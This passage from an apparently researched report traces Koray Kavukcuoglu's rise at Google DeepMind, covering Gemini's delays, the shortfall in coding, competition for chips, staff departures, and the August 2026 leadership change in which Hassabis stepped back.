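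Under the memo, Kavukcuoglu remained chief technology officer of Google DeepMind and reported to Hassabis in that job. As chief AI architect, he became a senior vice president of Google and reported directly to Pichai, who was Hassabis's own boss. Formally, the first job covered models and the second covered products, but the two overlapped because the lab now ran the Gemini app itself. The new role let Kavukcuoglu take a question about Gemini to Pichai without going through Hassabis.

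Four people told Cai that some of the lab's other leaders lost influence in the following months, while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in deciding Gemini's direction. The new title probably formalized a change already under way, since he had taken over supervising model development by around that time.

The job also required him to move from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, while Hassabis stayed in London. The move later became evidence in the argument over whether Google was shifting control of its AI to California.

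### Gemini 3, November 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, five months after Kavukcuoglu became chief AI architect. He announced it with Pichai and Hassabis (Willison, 2025). Longport's *How can Gemini turn the tide?*, an account of an interview with Kavukcuoglu, reports that Google put the model into Search and other products the same day. Pichai had appointed him to speed up this kind of integration.

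The model could design an interface to suit a request, such as a mortgage calculator or an interactive physics simulation. Google released a programming tool called Antigravity with it. According to Fortune (2025), Antigravity's AI agents could use the code editor, the command line and a web browser directly, so they could write a program, run it and look for bugs with less help. Earlier tools usually placed a chatbot beside the programmer's code.

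Bergen and Purnell (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'*, that Gemini 3 Pro went to the top of two closely watched rankings, LMArena and Humanity's Last Exam. On LMArena, people compare two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and the site calculates each model's score from the votes. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by specialists in many academic subjects. An answer can please voters without being correct, so leading both rankings was stronger evidence of the model's ability than leading either one. The chief executive of Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, later told Nolan that Gemini 3 had also been first for a time on the company's intelligence index.

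The model was well received outside Google too. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "clearly a tier 1 LLM" (large language model). OpenAI declared a "code red", three years after ChatGPT had prompted one at Google.

Google's position with consumers was less clear. It said in November that 650 million people used the Gemini app, while OpenAI had recently reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. As of October, before the new model came out, Gemini had 73 million monthly downloads and ChatGPT had 93 million.

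Alphabet's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion between mid-October and 25 November. Gemini 3 can explain only part of this, because the rise began a month before the model's release. Warren Buffett's company had also bought a $4.9 billion stake in Alphabet, and there were reports that Meta might buy Google's TPUs. Alphabet's shares rose about 65% by the end of 2025, which Lichtenberg attributed to Gemini 3 and Google's popular image generator, Nano Banana.

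If Cai's sources are right about the dates, Kavukcuoglu was in charge of model development during at least the last months of work on Gemini 3 and shares responsibility for the result. It is harder to say which decisions were his, because Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were still at Google and the technical leads' job was to set the model's direction. After the release, Kavukcuoglu discussed the model with Logan Kilpatrick on a company podcast. Google's *Be in the know of what's next* lists the areas they picked out for further work: following instructions, calling other software tools and working well in more languages and countries. A model that ignores an instruction or calls the wrong tool can break a product built on it. In the interview that Longport described, Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that Google had been behind.

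Kavukcuoglu got little of the public credit. Bergen and Purnell wrote about Hassabis and Pichai in their account of Google's recovery but didn't mention him. When Hassabis discussed the Gemini models with Fortune in February 2026, he praised Brin for being "in the weeds, programming". By then Google was already losing its lead as Anthropic and OpenAI released new models.

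## The lab Kavukcuoglu took over: models, computing power and people in 2026

Google returned to the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) reports that the model scored four points more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and cost less than half as much to run. It was still Google's newest Pro model when Kavukcuoglu took over on 5 August. By then Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead, especially in coding, and several of the lab's best-known researchers had left. Meanwhile, Google's business was growing fast.

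### The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at its I/O developer conference in May and promised the Pro version for June. The company said it was already using Pro internally, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*.

Citing Bloomberg, Li wrote in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* that Google changed Gemini's training data in late June, hoping to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. Google missed its June date for the model and another in mid-July. Nolan counts three missed deadlines but gives only these two. Bloomberg's July story, based on 10 current and former employees according to Reuters, described the model as months behind schedule, although the public date had passed only a few weeks earlier. An earlier internal deadline would explain both Nolan's count and Bloomberg's description.

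Google also discarded some internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). A Pro model costs more to run, so customers have little reason to pay for one that is only slightly better. Flash was also improving. On 21 July Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheaper model called 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and fixes security flaws. Pichai said 3.6 Flash scored more than 10 points higher than the previous version on a coding benchmark while using fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes (Sophia and Cai, *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*).

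Customers had mixed opinions of 3.5 Flash. The design company Figma praised its balance of speed and quality, while the education platform Platzi found it slow, more expensive than earlier versions and less capable than competing models, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro*.

Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* on 22 July that 3.5 Pro was in testing and that Google had started pretraining Gemini 4, its most ambitious training run so far. He also said the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models" (quoted in The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*). Pretraining produces the base model, and post-training can improve it only so far. Pichai evidently didn't expect 3.5 Pro to bring Google level with its rivals. Google had still not released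 3.5 Pro on 5 August.

Google's strongest available model at that point was 3.6 Flash. Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that it ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on the company's index. That made Google sixth or seventh among developers, six months after it had been first. He also said Google's models were significantly behind on tests of coding agents. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, put the gap in coding ability at roughly six months.

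The market was changing quickly. Between February and late June, Anthropic released two significant updates to Claude Opus and introduced Mythos, a new class of model that led the world at long programming and cybersecurity tasks, according to Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*.

### Why Google fell behind in coding

One of Nolan's engineers said the problem began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and agents. An employee who had worked on model training gave a similar explanation in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Both spoke anonymously, so they could be the same person. Google's choice was understandable at the time, because ChatGPT threatened the business that earned most of its money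 and coding tools had far fewer customers.

Coding agents also mattered to many people who don't program. A coding agent plans a step, writes code or runs a command, reads the result, corrects its mistakes, and repeats this until the job is finished. The same process can organise a folder of files or draft a document. Anthropic built Cowork, a tool for office work, on the technology behind its programming tool Claude Code, and OpenAI's coding technology similarly supported its all-purpose "super app". A lab with a weak coding agent was therefore also at a disadvantage in building a general assistant.

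Google's organisation made it harder to catch up. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Digital Today, Google DeepMind, Cloud, Core, Labs and Android were all developing AI coding in different ways, and it was unclear who was in charge. At first, according to 杨 in *谷歌大跌5%！*, Google restricted its employees' use of Gemini to write or analyse code because it feared that proprietary code would leak into the training data. Google later relaxed the rule, but it had lost many chances to learn from its own engineers where the model failed.

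Some engineers also believed that people should write all important code. Others preferred Claude Code to Google's tools. Google banned it for security reasons but allowed exceptions, and three former employees told Bloomberg that some Gemini teams used it. By April 2026, AI was generating 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. Google had therefore overcome much of the resistance, though the figure doesn't measure how well Gemini performed against other companies' models.

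Cai's sources said that disagreements among Gemini's project leaders had left coding short of resources, and that bureaucracy made Google slower than its rivals to release models. Perfil's *Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro y aumenta la inquietud* (2026) reported that each launch involved many departments because Google was trying to fit AI into products including Search, Maps and YouTube.

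In April, Google's leaders were anxious about losing the market for coding tools and were trying to unite some of the company's projects, according to The Star's *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026). As Anthropic previewed Mythos that month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall and urged the lab to move faster. Two people familiar with his remarks told Cai that Brin had pressed key AI staff in recent months to commit fully to Gemini.

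Former employees said in The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* that competing factions held back Brin's coding campaign. The lab did form a new coding team under the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud, and Google brought most of its developer tools together under Antigravity. Olson (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, thought this was a good start but that Pichai also needed to change the company's incentives and management.

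Pichai conceded on the July earnings call that coding and agentic coding needed to improve, but said Google was still at the frontier in many other areas. A spokesperson told Nolan that teams were focused on the problem. Google emphasised to Bloomberg how quickly it was releasing other models and how low their prices were.

### Kavukcuoglu's share of the responsibility

Kavukcuoglu was an insider, and some of the lab's problems may have arisen under him. If Cai's sources are right about when he took over model development, he was already in charge of it during the summer when, by the engineer's account, the lab neglected coding. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* quotes a source who said he had also been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases.

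By July 2026 he was also working, as chief AI architect, to unite the internal coding tools, but divisions were still building their own a year after he was appointed to that post.

Kavukcuoglu shared these decisions with others. Hassabis and Pichai were above him, Gemini had separate technical leads, and defending Search was a priority for the whole company. He also couldn't simply order more chips. Still, anyone who credits him with Gemini 3 should also hold him partly responsible for the delay of 3.5 Pro.

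### Competition for chips

In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better but concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google. He left and founded a startup, Elorian. Bloomberg reported this in a May 2026 article, which Advisor Perspectives republished.

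Cloud customers pay Google for the TPUs they use, while a researcher's experiment may never earn anything. Google had agreed to share its chips with Anthropic and Meta, which were competitors as well as cloud customers. Sharing them brought in money that could pay for more data centres, but left fewer chips for Gemini in the short term.

Researchers inside the lab also competed for computing power. Individual researchers could draw on a shared pool, but it shrank whenever Google was training a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one such training run, and some people abandoned their work. Dai said researchers who wanted more chips often chose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini, because leaders found these easier to justify.

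Before the merger, Google Brain allocated chips through a kind of market. Researchers received credits to spend on chips, whose price rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. This system gave individual researchers more freedom to pursue unfashionable ideas, though it would be a poor way to assemble the many chips needed for one large model.

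Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on AlphaGo and Gemini, thought Google was giving too little computing power to post-training. He believed reinforcement learning was the next frontier but wasn't sure the lab would pursue it. In 2024 he left to found ReflectionAI with his colleague Misha Laskin. Reinforcement learning suits coding particularly well because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. If Antonoglou was right, Google began to fall behind in coding before the summer of 2025.

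Managers could also offer people more computing power to persuade them to stay. Anna Goldie said Google DeepMind did this when she was planning to leave. She left anyway and founded Ricursive Intelligence with Azalia Mirhoseini, another researcher from the lab. She found about as much computing power outside Google as it had offered her.

Dai, Antonoglou and Goldie all run companies that compete with Google for researchers, so they have reason to present Google as a frustrating place to work. Google replied that it had a rigorous process for balancing the needs of users and customers against long-term research. Pichai said company leaders made sure the lab had what it needed to build leading models. Both statements are compatible with what the former employees described, since a company can give Gemini plenty of chips and have few left for anything else.

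### The second-quarter results

Alphabet's results for April to June 2026 showed how much money AI was bringing in and how much it was costing. These are the main figures, in billions of dollars, with Cloud's 2025 revenue worked out from its growth rate:

| | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 96.4 | 119.8 |
| Google Cloud revenue | 13.6 | 24.8 |
| Google Cloud operating profit | 2.8 | 8.8 |
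| Total operating profit | 31.3 | 40.8 |
| Net income | 28.2 | 112.2 |
| Free cash flow | 5.3 | −5.9 |

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital spending, which at Alphabet goes largely to data centres and their equipment. Operations produced $39.07 billion in the quarter and capital spending was $44.92 billion, according to BTW Media. Albergotti wrote that free cash flow was negative for the first time since Google went public in 2004. It had been $10.1 billion in the first quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet's AI capex problem grows*.

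The company was not short of money. Its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was still positive, at $53.3 billion, and it had raised about $70 billion during the quarter by selling shares and bonds.

Alphabet's net income overstates how much its own business earned. According to Fortune (2026), most of it came from a rise in the value of Alphabet's stakes in other companies, chiefly SpaceX, which went public in June. These gains added $77.1 billion. Without them, net income would have been about $35 billion, roughly a quarter more than a year earlier.

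Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by $15 billion, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Pichai said the company still couldn't supply as much computing power as customers wanted. Google Cloud had $514 billion in contracted work that it had not yet counted as revenue, up from $460 billion three months earlier, so the lab could expect strong competition from cloud customers for the new chips as well.

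Despite the growth, Alphabet's shares fell more than 3% in after-hours trading on 22 July. Sophia and Cai linked a decline of about 9% in the shares since the end of April to the delays in Gemini and the loss of senior people.

### Who left before August

The departures that most alarmed investors came in June. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's technical co-leads, announced on Thursday, June 18, that he was going to OpenAI. Within about two days, John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. Shazeer had returned to Google less than two years earlier, in a 2024 deal for which the company reportedly paid $2.7 billion.

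Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two other London-based AlphaFold veterans, also left for Anthropic. David Silver, who had shared lead credit with Kavukcuoglu on the DQN paper, had already left to start his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. By July, Pichai was listing it among Google Cloud's customers. Some other employees resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly explained his decision when Kahn wrote about them in June. OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public within months, which could make their shares extremely valuable. Nolan's sources said many engineers were moving for this reason. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that money was Jumper's main motive and thought he must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. Science had become less of a priority at Google DeepMind since ChatGPT's release,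 while Anthropic was planning more work in biology.

Current and former employees also told Kahn that the lab was bureaucratic and risk-averse. Shazeer is thought to have made the same complaint in an anonymous memo before leaving Google the first time, in 2021.

Those who stayed were working very hard. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that people were burning out. Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that poor morale was contributing to model delays. The delays were probably hurting morale too, since some of the same people blamed their exhaustion on always being a step behind.

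Google paid some employees large retention bonuses, and had raised pay earlier when Meta was making aggressive offers to AI researchers. It also gave some researchers stock awards that vested, or became theirs to keep, faster than usual. Such awards make staying more attractive at first, but employees give up less by leaving once the shares have vested.

Google denied that it was losing people in unusual numbers. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted. These figures are good evidence against a general exodus, but they show little about the loss of leaders, because an attrition rate counts Shazeer's departure the same as a new recruit's.

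### What Google still had

The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users, up from 750 million in February, and its daily users had tripled in a year. Google could also use Search to reach people who had never chosen an AI app. AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, had passed one billion monthly users, and Google had cut the cost of its answers to the lowest level since launch.

Developers had downloaded Gemma, a family of open models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, more than 900 million times. Gemma 4, the latest generation, had accounted for over 300 million of these downloads since April, though one developer can download a model many times. In July, Google's models processed about 22 billion tokens a minute for outside software through its APIs, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. But no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers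 access to models from many companies.

Google Cloud grew 82%, while analysts had expected 64%. Part of the demand was for computing power rather than for Gemini, so the figure reflects Google's chips and data centres as much as its models. Google had also begun to record revenue from selling complete TPU systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable business to support them if their models fell behind.

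For this reason, Hill-Smith thought Google could do very well in AI without having the best model. Two days after the leadership change, Albergotti (2026) made a similar argument in *Google doesn't need the LLM crown*, saying that companies were now competing to use AI for real tasks and that being first in the rankings mattered less. The argument is strongest for quick answers in Search, where a cheap model is often good enough, and weaker for long programming jobs, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin hours of work. But Pichai had told analysts in July that Google remained "very committed" to the leading edge, and Kavukcuoglu was now responsible for delivering Gemini 4.

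## The appointment of 5 August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis told Google DeepMind's staff about the change in two memos on Wednesday, 5 August, and Google published both on its blog. Kavukcuoglu also sent staff a message. Most staff learned the news only as it became public, according to Cai.

### The messages to staff

In Pichai's account of the change, Google had to speed up its work on models and products, which would be Kavukcuoglu's job, while Hassabis would give his full attention to the future of AGI and science. Pichai came closest to criticism when he wrote that the company was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve", which he didn't name. Neither he nor Hassabis mentioned Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model Google had promised for June. Pichai wrote instead about the popularity of Flash and Gemma, and Hassabis about progress on Gemini 4.

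Hassabis told staff that he now felt AGI was close and was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to have time for the big picture. He would keep working with Pichai on AGI strategy and would advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders from the lab's new London offices, Platform 37.

Kavukcuoglu wrote mainly about delivery. Google left his message out of its blog post, but Axios printed three sentences of it. He wrote that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity would not change, and that his main concern was to give the lab the clearest possible path to delivering its plans for Gemini. He added that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity". Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) includes his public post on X, in which he thanked Pichai and said the lab was doubling down on Gemini models, frontier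 AI research and products. This is close to Pichai's description of the job. Kavukcuoglu didn't say in these passages what the lab would stop doing to meet this priority.

### What the job includes

Pichai said Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* interprets "developer teams" as Google's AI developer platforms, which would include AI Studio and the Gemini API. Kavukcuoglu therefore took charge of both the research and the products of the enlarged lab that Pichai had put together in 2024 and 2025. A Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at the lab. He also remained Google's chief AI architect, responsible for getting Gemini into other divisions' products.

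Hassabis kept his role at Isomorphic Labs and gained two titles, chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Cai reported in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that the chief scientist post was new. An Alphabet spokesperson said Hassabis would work on research and strategy related to AGI's effects on society and would have few direct reports. Engadget noted that DeepMind had not traditionally had a chair separate from its executive leadership.

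It is less clear who took charge of the lab's scientific research, such as its work in biology. Pichai discussed science in the part of his memo about Hassabis, but he didn't transfer any of the lab's teams to him. The scientific researchers presumably stayed under Kavukcuoglu, with Hassabis as an adviser. Google had recently disbanded the most famous science team, the AlphaFold group, reassigning some members while others left.

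At a meeting of the whole unit on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams were moving out of the lab and would report to corporate managers elsewhere in Google, two people told Cai.

### What changed and what did not

Kavukcuoglu had already been doing much of this job. He had been a senior vice president reporting to Pichai since June 2025, so neither the rank nor the access was new.

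| | June 2025 to 5 August 2026 | From 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kavukcuoglu's post in the lab | Chief technology officer | Senior vice president, in charge of the lab |
| His Google-wide post | Chief AI architect | Chief AI architect |
| His boss | Hassabis for the lab post, Pichai for the Google-wide post | Pichai for both |
| Gemini model development | Kavukcuoglu, under Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu |
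| Frontier research, Gemini app and developer teams | Hassabis, as head of the lab | Kavukcuoglu |
| Chief executive of the lab | Hassabis | Nobody |
| Chair of the lab | Nobody | Hassabis |

The main changes were that Kavukcuoglu took control of the whole lab and stopped reporting to Hassabis. The Next Web called the second change the real promotion. Before August, for example, Hassabis could have stopped him from moving researchers from a long-term science project to Gemini, and Kavukcuoglu would have had to appeal to Pichai or give up. He can now make that decision himself.

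Peers (2026), a columnist at The Information, thought the change was much smaller, writing in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day and Hassabis would remain its public face. This is largely right about Gemini but less convincing for the rest of the lab, because Cai's five sources said only that Kavukcuoglu had taken over supervising model development.

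Neither Pichai nor Hassabis explained why the lab would have no chief executive, and neither named a new chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, as Hassabis did, and the final say gives him most of a chief executive's authority. Axios reported that some employees still saw the lesser title as a loss of influence for the lab.

### Four departures for Discovery Loop

Pichai announced at the end of his memo that Jeff Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that the new company's website, which went live the same day, listed two more founders, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

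Their company, Discovery Loop, plans to automate research. According to 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026), the founders want an AI system to propose an idea, design and run an experiment, study the result, use it to decide what to try next, and keep repeating this cycle. They intend to apply it to machine learning as well as to other science and engineering, so one use would be to improve AI itself. Sergey Brin had been pushing Google DeepMind in the same direction.

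Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Dean told the New York Times that the founders might make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest, which would be harder at a public company such as Google.

Alphabet is investing in Discovery Loop's first round of funding, which is led by two venture capital firms, Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, according to the startup's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). Google hasn't disclosed the size of its investment. Alphabet also agreed to a long-term partnership to supply computing power, and Pichai wrote that the two companies would do some research together. Engadget wrote that the deal looked a bit like circular financing, because Discovery Loop will spend some of the money on Google's cloud services.

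A Google spokesperson told Axios that the four departures and the lab's change of leadership were not connected. The known timing gives this some support. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a new role for Hassabis, while the founders of Discovery Loop told Wired that their idea had come together only weeks earlier. But Google clearly coordinated the announcements, since Pichai put both in one memo, and Alphabet gave Cai no details about what had led to the moves or why they coincided. 凤凰网 mentioned unconfirmed reports that Pichai had tried several times to persuade Dean and some of the others to stay.

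Engadget wrote that Hassabis became chief scientist because Dean was giving up that position, but the two posts were different. Dean had been chief scientist of Google, and Pichai didn't name anyone to replace him.

### What the departures took from the lab

Noam Shazeer had left in June, and once Dean and Vinyals also left, Kavukcuoglu had none of Gemini's three technical co-leads. Google had recently begun pretraining Gemini 4. Pichai announced no successors to the three, though Gemini still had other leaders.

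The other two founders had worked on more basic technology. Between 2003 and 2006, Ghemawat and Dean published the designs of three systems for storing and processing data across many machines, and Google still relies on much of the infrastructure they built together. Training a large model requires similar skills, because thousands of chips have to work on one job without constant interruptions. Le co-founded Google Brain and, with Vinyals and Ilya Sutskever, wrote an influential 2014 paper on neural networks that turn one sequence, such as an English sentence, into another, such as its French translation.

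The practical loss may have been smaller than these careers suggest. Peers reported talk inside Google that Dean had become less central to Gemini, although employees still revered him. Vinyals was probably harder to replace, if only because nobody reported similar talk about him.

The departures also affected work unrelated to Gemini. Three people told Cai that employees under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to pursue their own research. Google didn't immediately say what would happen to these teams, and some staff feared that the lab would lose its protection against commercial pressure. Early in his tenure, Kavukcuoglu had to decide whether to keep such projects or move their people and chips to Gemini.

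Kavukcuoglu may also have benefited from Dean and Vinyals leaving, since fewer people had the standing to oppose him. Two of Cai's sources had partly blamed Gemini's problems on disagreements among its leaders. Decisions could now be quicker, but fewer people can stop a bad one.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

News organisations gave different figures for the fall in Alphabet's shares on 5 August because they published at different times. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, put it at around 5% at 2:43 p.m. in New York, when the market was still open. According to 凤凰网, the shares were down more than 5% at their lowest point and closed down 4.03% at $362.43. The closing figure is consistent with Cai's 4% and the "more than 4%" in SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), published that evening.

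The closing price implies a loss of about $15 a share, and 凤凰网 put the day's loss in market value at roughly $180 billion. Investors learned about Kavukcuoglu's promotion, Hassabis's move and the four departures at almost the same time, so the share price can't show which of these worried them or what they thought of Kavukcuoglu. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Cai that Google had plenty of talent but that losing these four people "will leave a mark for some time".

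### Reactions inside and outside Google

Axios called the change the biggest upheaval among AI executives since OpenAI temporarily removed Sam Altman in 2023. Some of the harshest comments came from former employees. Peter J. Liu wrote on X that Gemini's leadership had left and that more talent would follow, though he later deleted the post. Rohan Anil, a former distinguished engineer at Google and co-founder of Core Automation, wrote that it was "so over" for Google. Both were quick reactions to the loss of famous colleagues, and neither is an argument against Kavukcuoglu. Constantin observed that nobody had questioned the choice of Kavukcuoglu.

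Dan Shipper, chief executive of the AI subscription service Every, wrote that Google had to catch up in coding to be competitive, but that Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. On this view, a lab head who put coding first would help Google in the short term, perhaps at the expense of research that Hassabis considered more important in the long run.

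The warmest welcome came from Google Cloud, whose senior leaders expected Kavukcuoglu to make Gemini more useful for products they could sell, a person with direct knowledge told Cai. Another source told Cai that they also hoped he would ease the conflict over TPUs. A source told Axios that he had handled Google's complicated internal politics well, which would help in negotiating that conflict. The Next Web described his task as execution rather than invention, and reported that some people already expected him to succeed Pichai one day.

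The prospect of a more commercial lab was less popular outside the company. Tech Brew's *Google's AI godfathers are logging off* suggested that Google now seemed less interested in advanced research than in selling Gemini subscriptions. Cloud's leaders expected much the same shift but thought Google needed it.

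## Did Google's AI power move from London to California?

Control of Gemini had largely moved to California in 2025, when Kavukcuoglu left London for Google's headquarters. In August 2026 he took charge of the rest of the lab as well. News coverage often treated the two changes as one. The Next Web argued that the real shift behind the announcement was Google moving its AI leadership from London to California.

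### The Next Web's case

The Next Web reported that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View in the past year and that oversight of Gemini had moved with him. It said the real promotion was that he now reported only to Pichai, and that some people saw him as Pichai's likely successor. It concluded that the strategy Hassabis had gathered in London "now sits in California".

The article cites other news organisations only on Hassabis's motives. It cites Semafor's report that he had been withdrawing for a year and Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's suspicion that he had lost a struggle for control. It gives no source for the geographic shift, the transfer of Gemini or the talk of succession.

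Other reporting supports most of these claims. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Kavukcuoglu would move to California, and five people told Cai that he had been in charge of model development for more than a year. The claim about reporting lines is a reasonable interpretation of public facts. The succession claim is the weakest, because The Next Web doesn't say who these people are or what they know of Pichai's plans, though The Information also raised the question in the headline of its column on the change.

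Pichai insists that Google is the only company with every layer of AI technology, from chips to products. The Next Web agrees that Google has the talent and computing power, but says it has lacked speed, which Kavukcuoglu now has to fix. If so, that was a practical reason to put the head of the lab in the same place as the product divisions, though the article doesn't make this argument.

### Why Hassabis stepped back

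Google and Hassabis presented the change as his own choice. The most direct evidence came from Albergotti, who cited two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking. Both said nobody had pushed him out. Hassabis had been passing Gemini and Google's consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu, and he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive rather than a scientist. Albergotti had interviewed him several times since ChatGPT appeared, and in June 2026 found him uninterested in discussing Google's AI products, even the successful ones. Recently Hassabis had been most animated when talking about Isomorphic Labs.

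Hassabis wanted more time to work on the effects of AGI and on future regulation, according to 赵's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*. In July he had proposed that the AI industry regulate itself through an American-led body modelled on FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. He had discussed the idea with politicians in several countries. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said that Hassabis had been acting as an AI statesman for some time while Kavukcuoglu ran the lab's research, and that the change merely formalised this.

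People close to Hassabis told the Financial Times that he felt relieved, according to King of Computer Media's *Google AI leadership shake-up* (2026). He would keep considerable influence without moving to the United States and have more time for Isomorphic Labs. The remark about moving suggests that running the lab from London was becoming difficult, though the summary includes no report that anyone had asked him to relocate.

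In the other account, Hassabis lost a struggle for control. After Gemini's failure with historical images in February 2024, he demanded more authority and got it, although he worked more than 5,000 miles from headquarters. The Next Web reports that, according to Olson, people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out at the top and thought Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred Hassabis. Google hadn't responded, and The Next Web called the claim informed speculation. That seems fair, since the article doesn't say when the suspected quarrel happened or what caused it.

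There is better evidence that other executives had become frustrated with Hassabis. The Financial Times reported this after speaking to a dozen people familiar with Google, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*. According to King of Computer Media's summary, they complained that he was dismissive about making money from AI. AlphaFold had caused tension because it was expensive to develop and Hassabis made it freely available. Cai also cites a 2025 Reuters investigation, which found that he had worked against some projects that might have brought in revenue or helped Google in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he had neglected the business.

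One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan said the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. If so, his gradual withdrawal was partly Google's decision.

Albergotti's sources were better placed to know what Hassabis wanted than the people Olson described, who only suspected a quarrel. But friends of a departing chief executive have a reason to call the departure voluntary. The two accounts are also partly compatible. Other executives may have wanted someone more commercial in charge at the same time that Hassabis wanted to do something else, so nobody would have had to force him out.

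The dates fit either account. Hassabis gained the Gemini app in October 2024, and only eight months later Pichai gave Hassabis's deputy a direct line to the top of the company. Hassabis may have welcomed the change as a way to hand over work he disliked, or may have been unable to prevent it. Few outsiders noticed its effect. In December 2025, Olson, in *Google's chess master is working on AI's killer app*, still described Hassabis as the person who ran Google's AI efforts.

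新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026) summarises a more dramatic account from the news site Pathfounders, which cited unnamed industry sources. According to Pathfounders, Hassabis had planned to leave Google at the same time as Jeff Dean. Managers feared that the share price would collapse if both departures became public together, so they persuaded him to become chair and leave within a year. This account is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times's report that he was optimistic about the new role. But one engineer told Nolan that colleagues wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave the company altogether.

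### Brin's influence

The Financial Times reported that the change cemented Brin's influence and that Kavukcuoglu now led Gemini's development from a desk next to Brin's. One of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing.

The desk matters because Brin, who has no executive title, relies on people with formal authority, as he did on Kavukcuoglu in 2025. Brin can now speak at any time to the person with the final say over the whole lab. Hassabis is at a disadvantage in informal discussions like these because when he starts work at 9 a.m. in London, it is 1 a.m. in Mountain View, though Google says he covers both time zones.

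King of Computer Media reported that Brin would directly oversee Gemini's development. This is probably an exaggeration, since Pichai gave that job to Kavukcuoglu and Cai described Brin's influence on model training as informal. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's recent involvement. The available reports also don't say that Brin chose Kavukcuoglu or decided that Hassabis should go. Even if Brin backed him, Kavukcuoglu may owe the job to Pichai, who had already promoted him once.

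### What employees said and what Google denied

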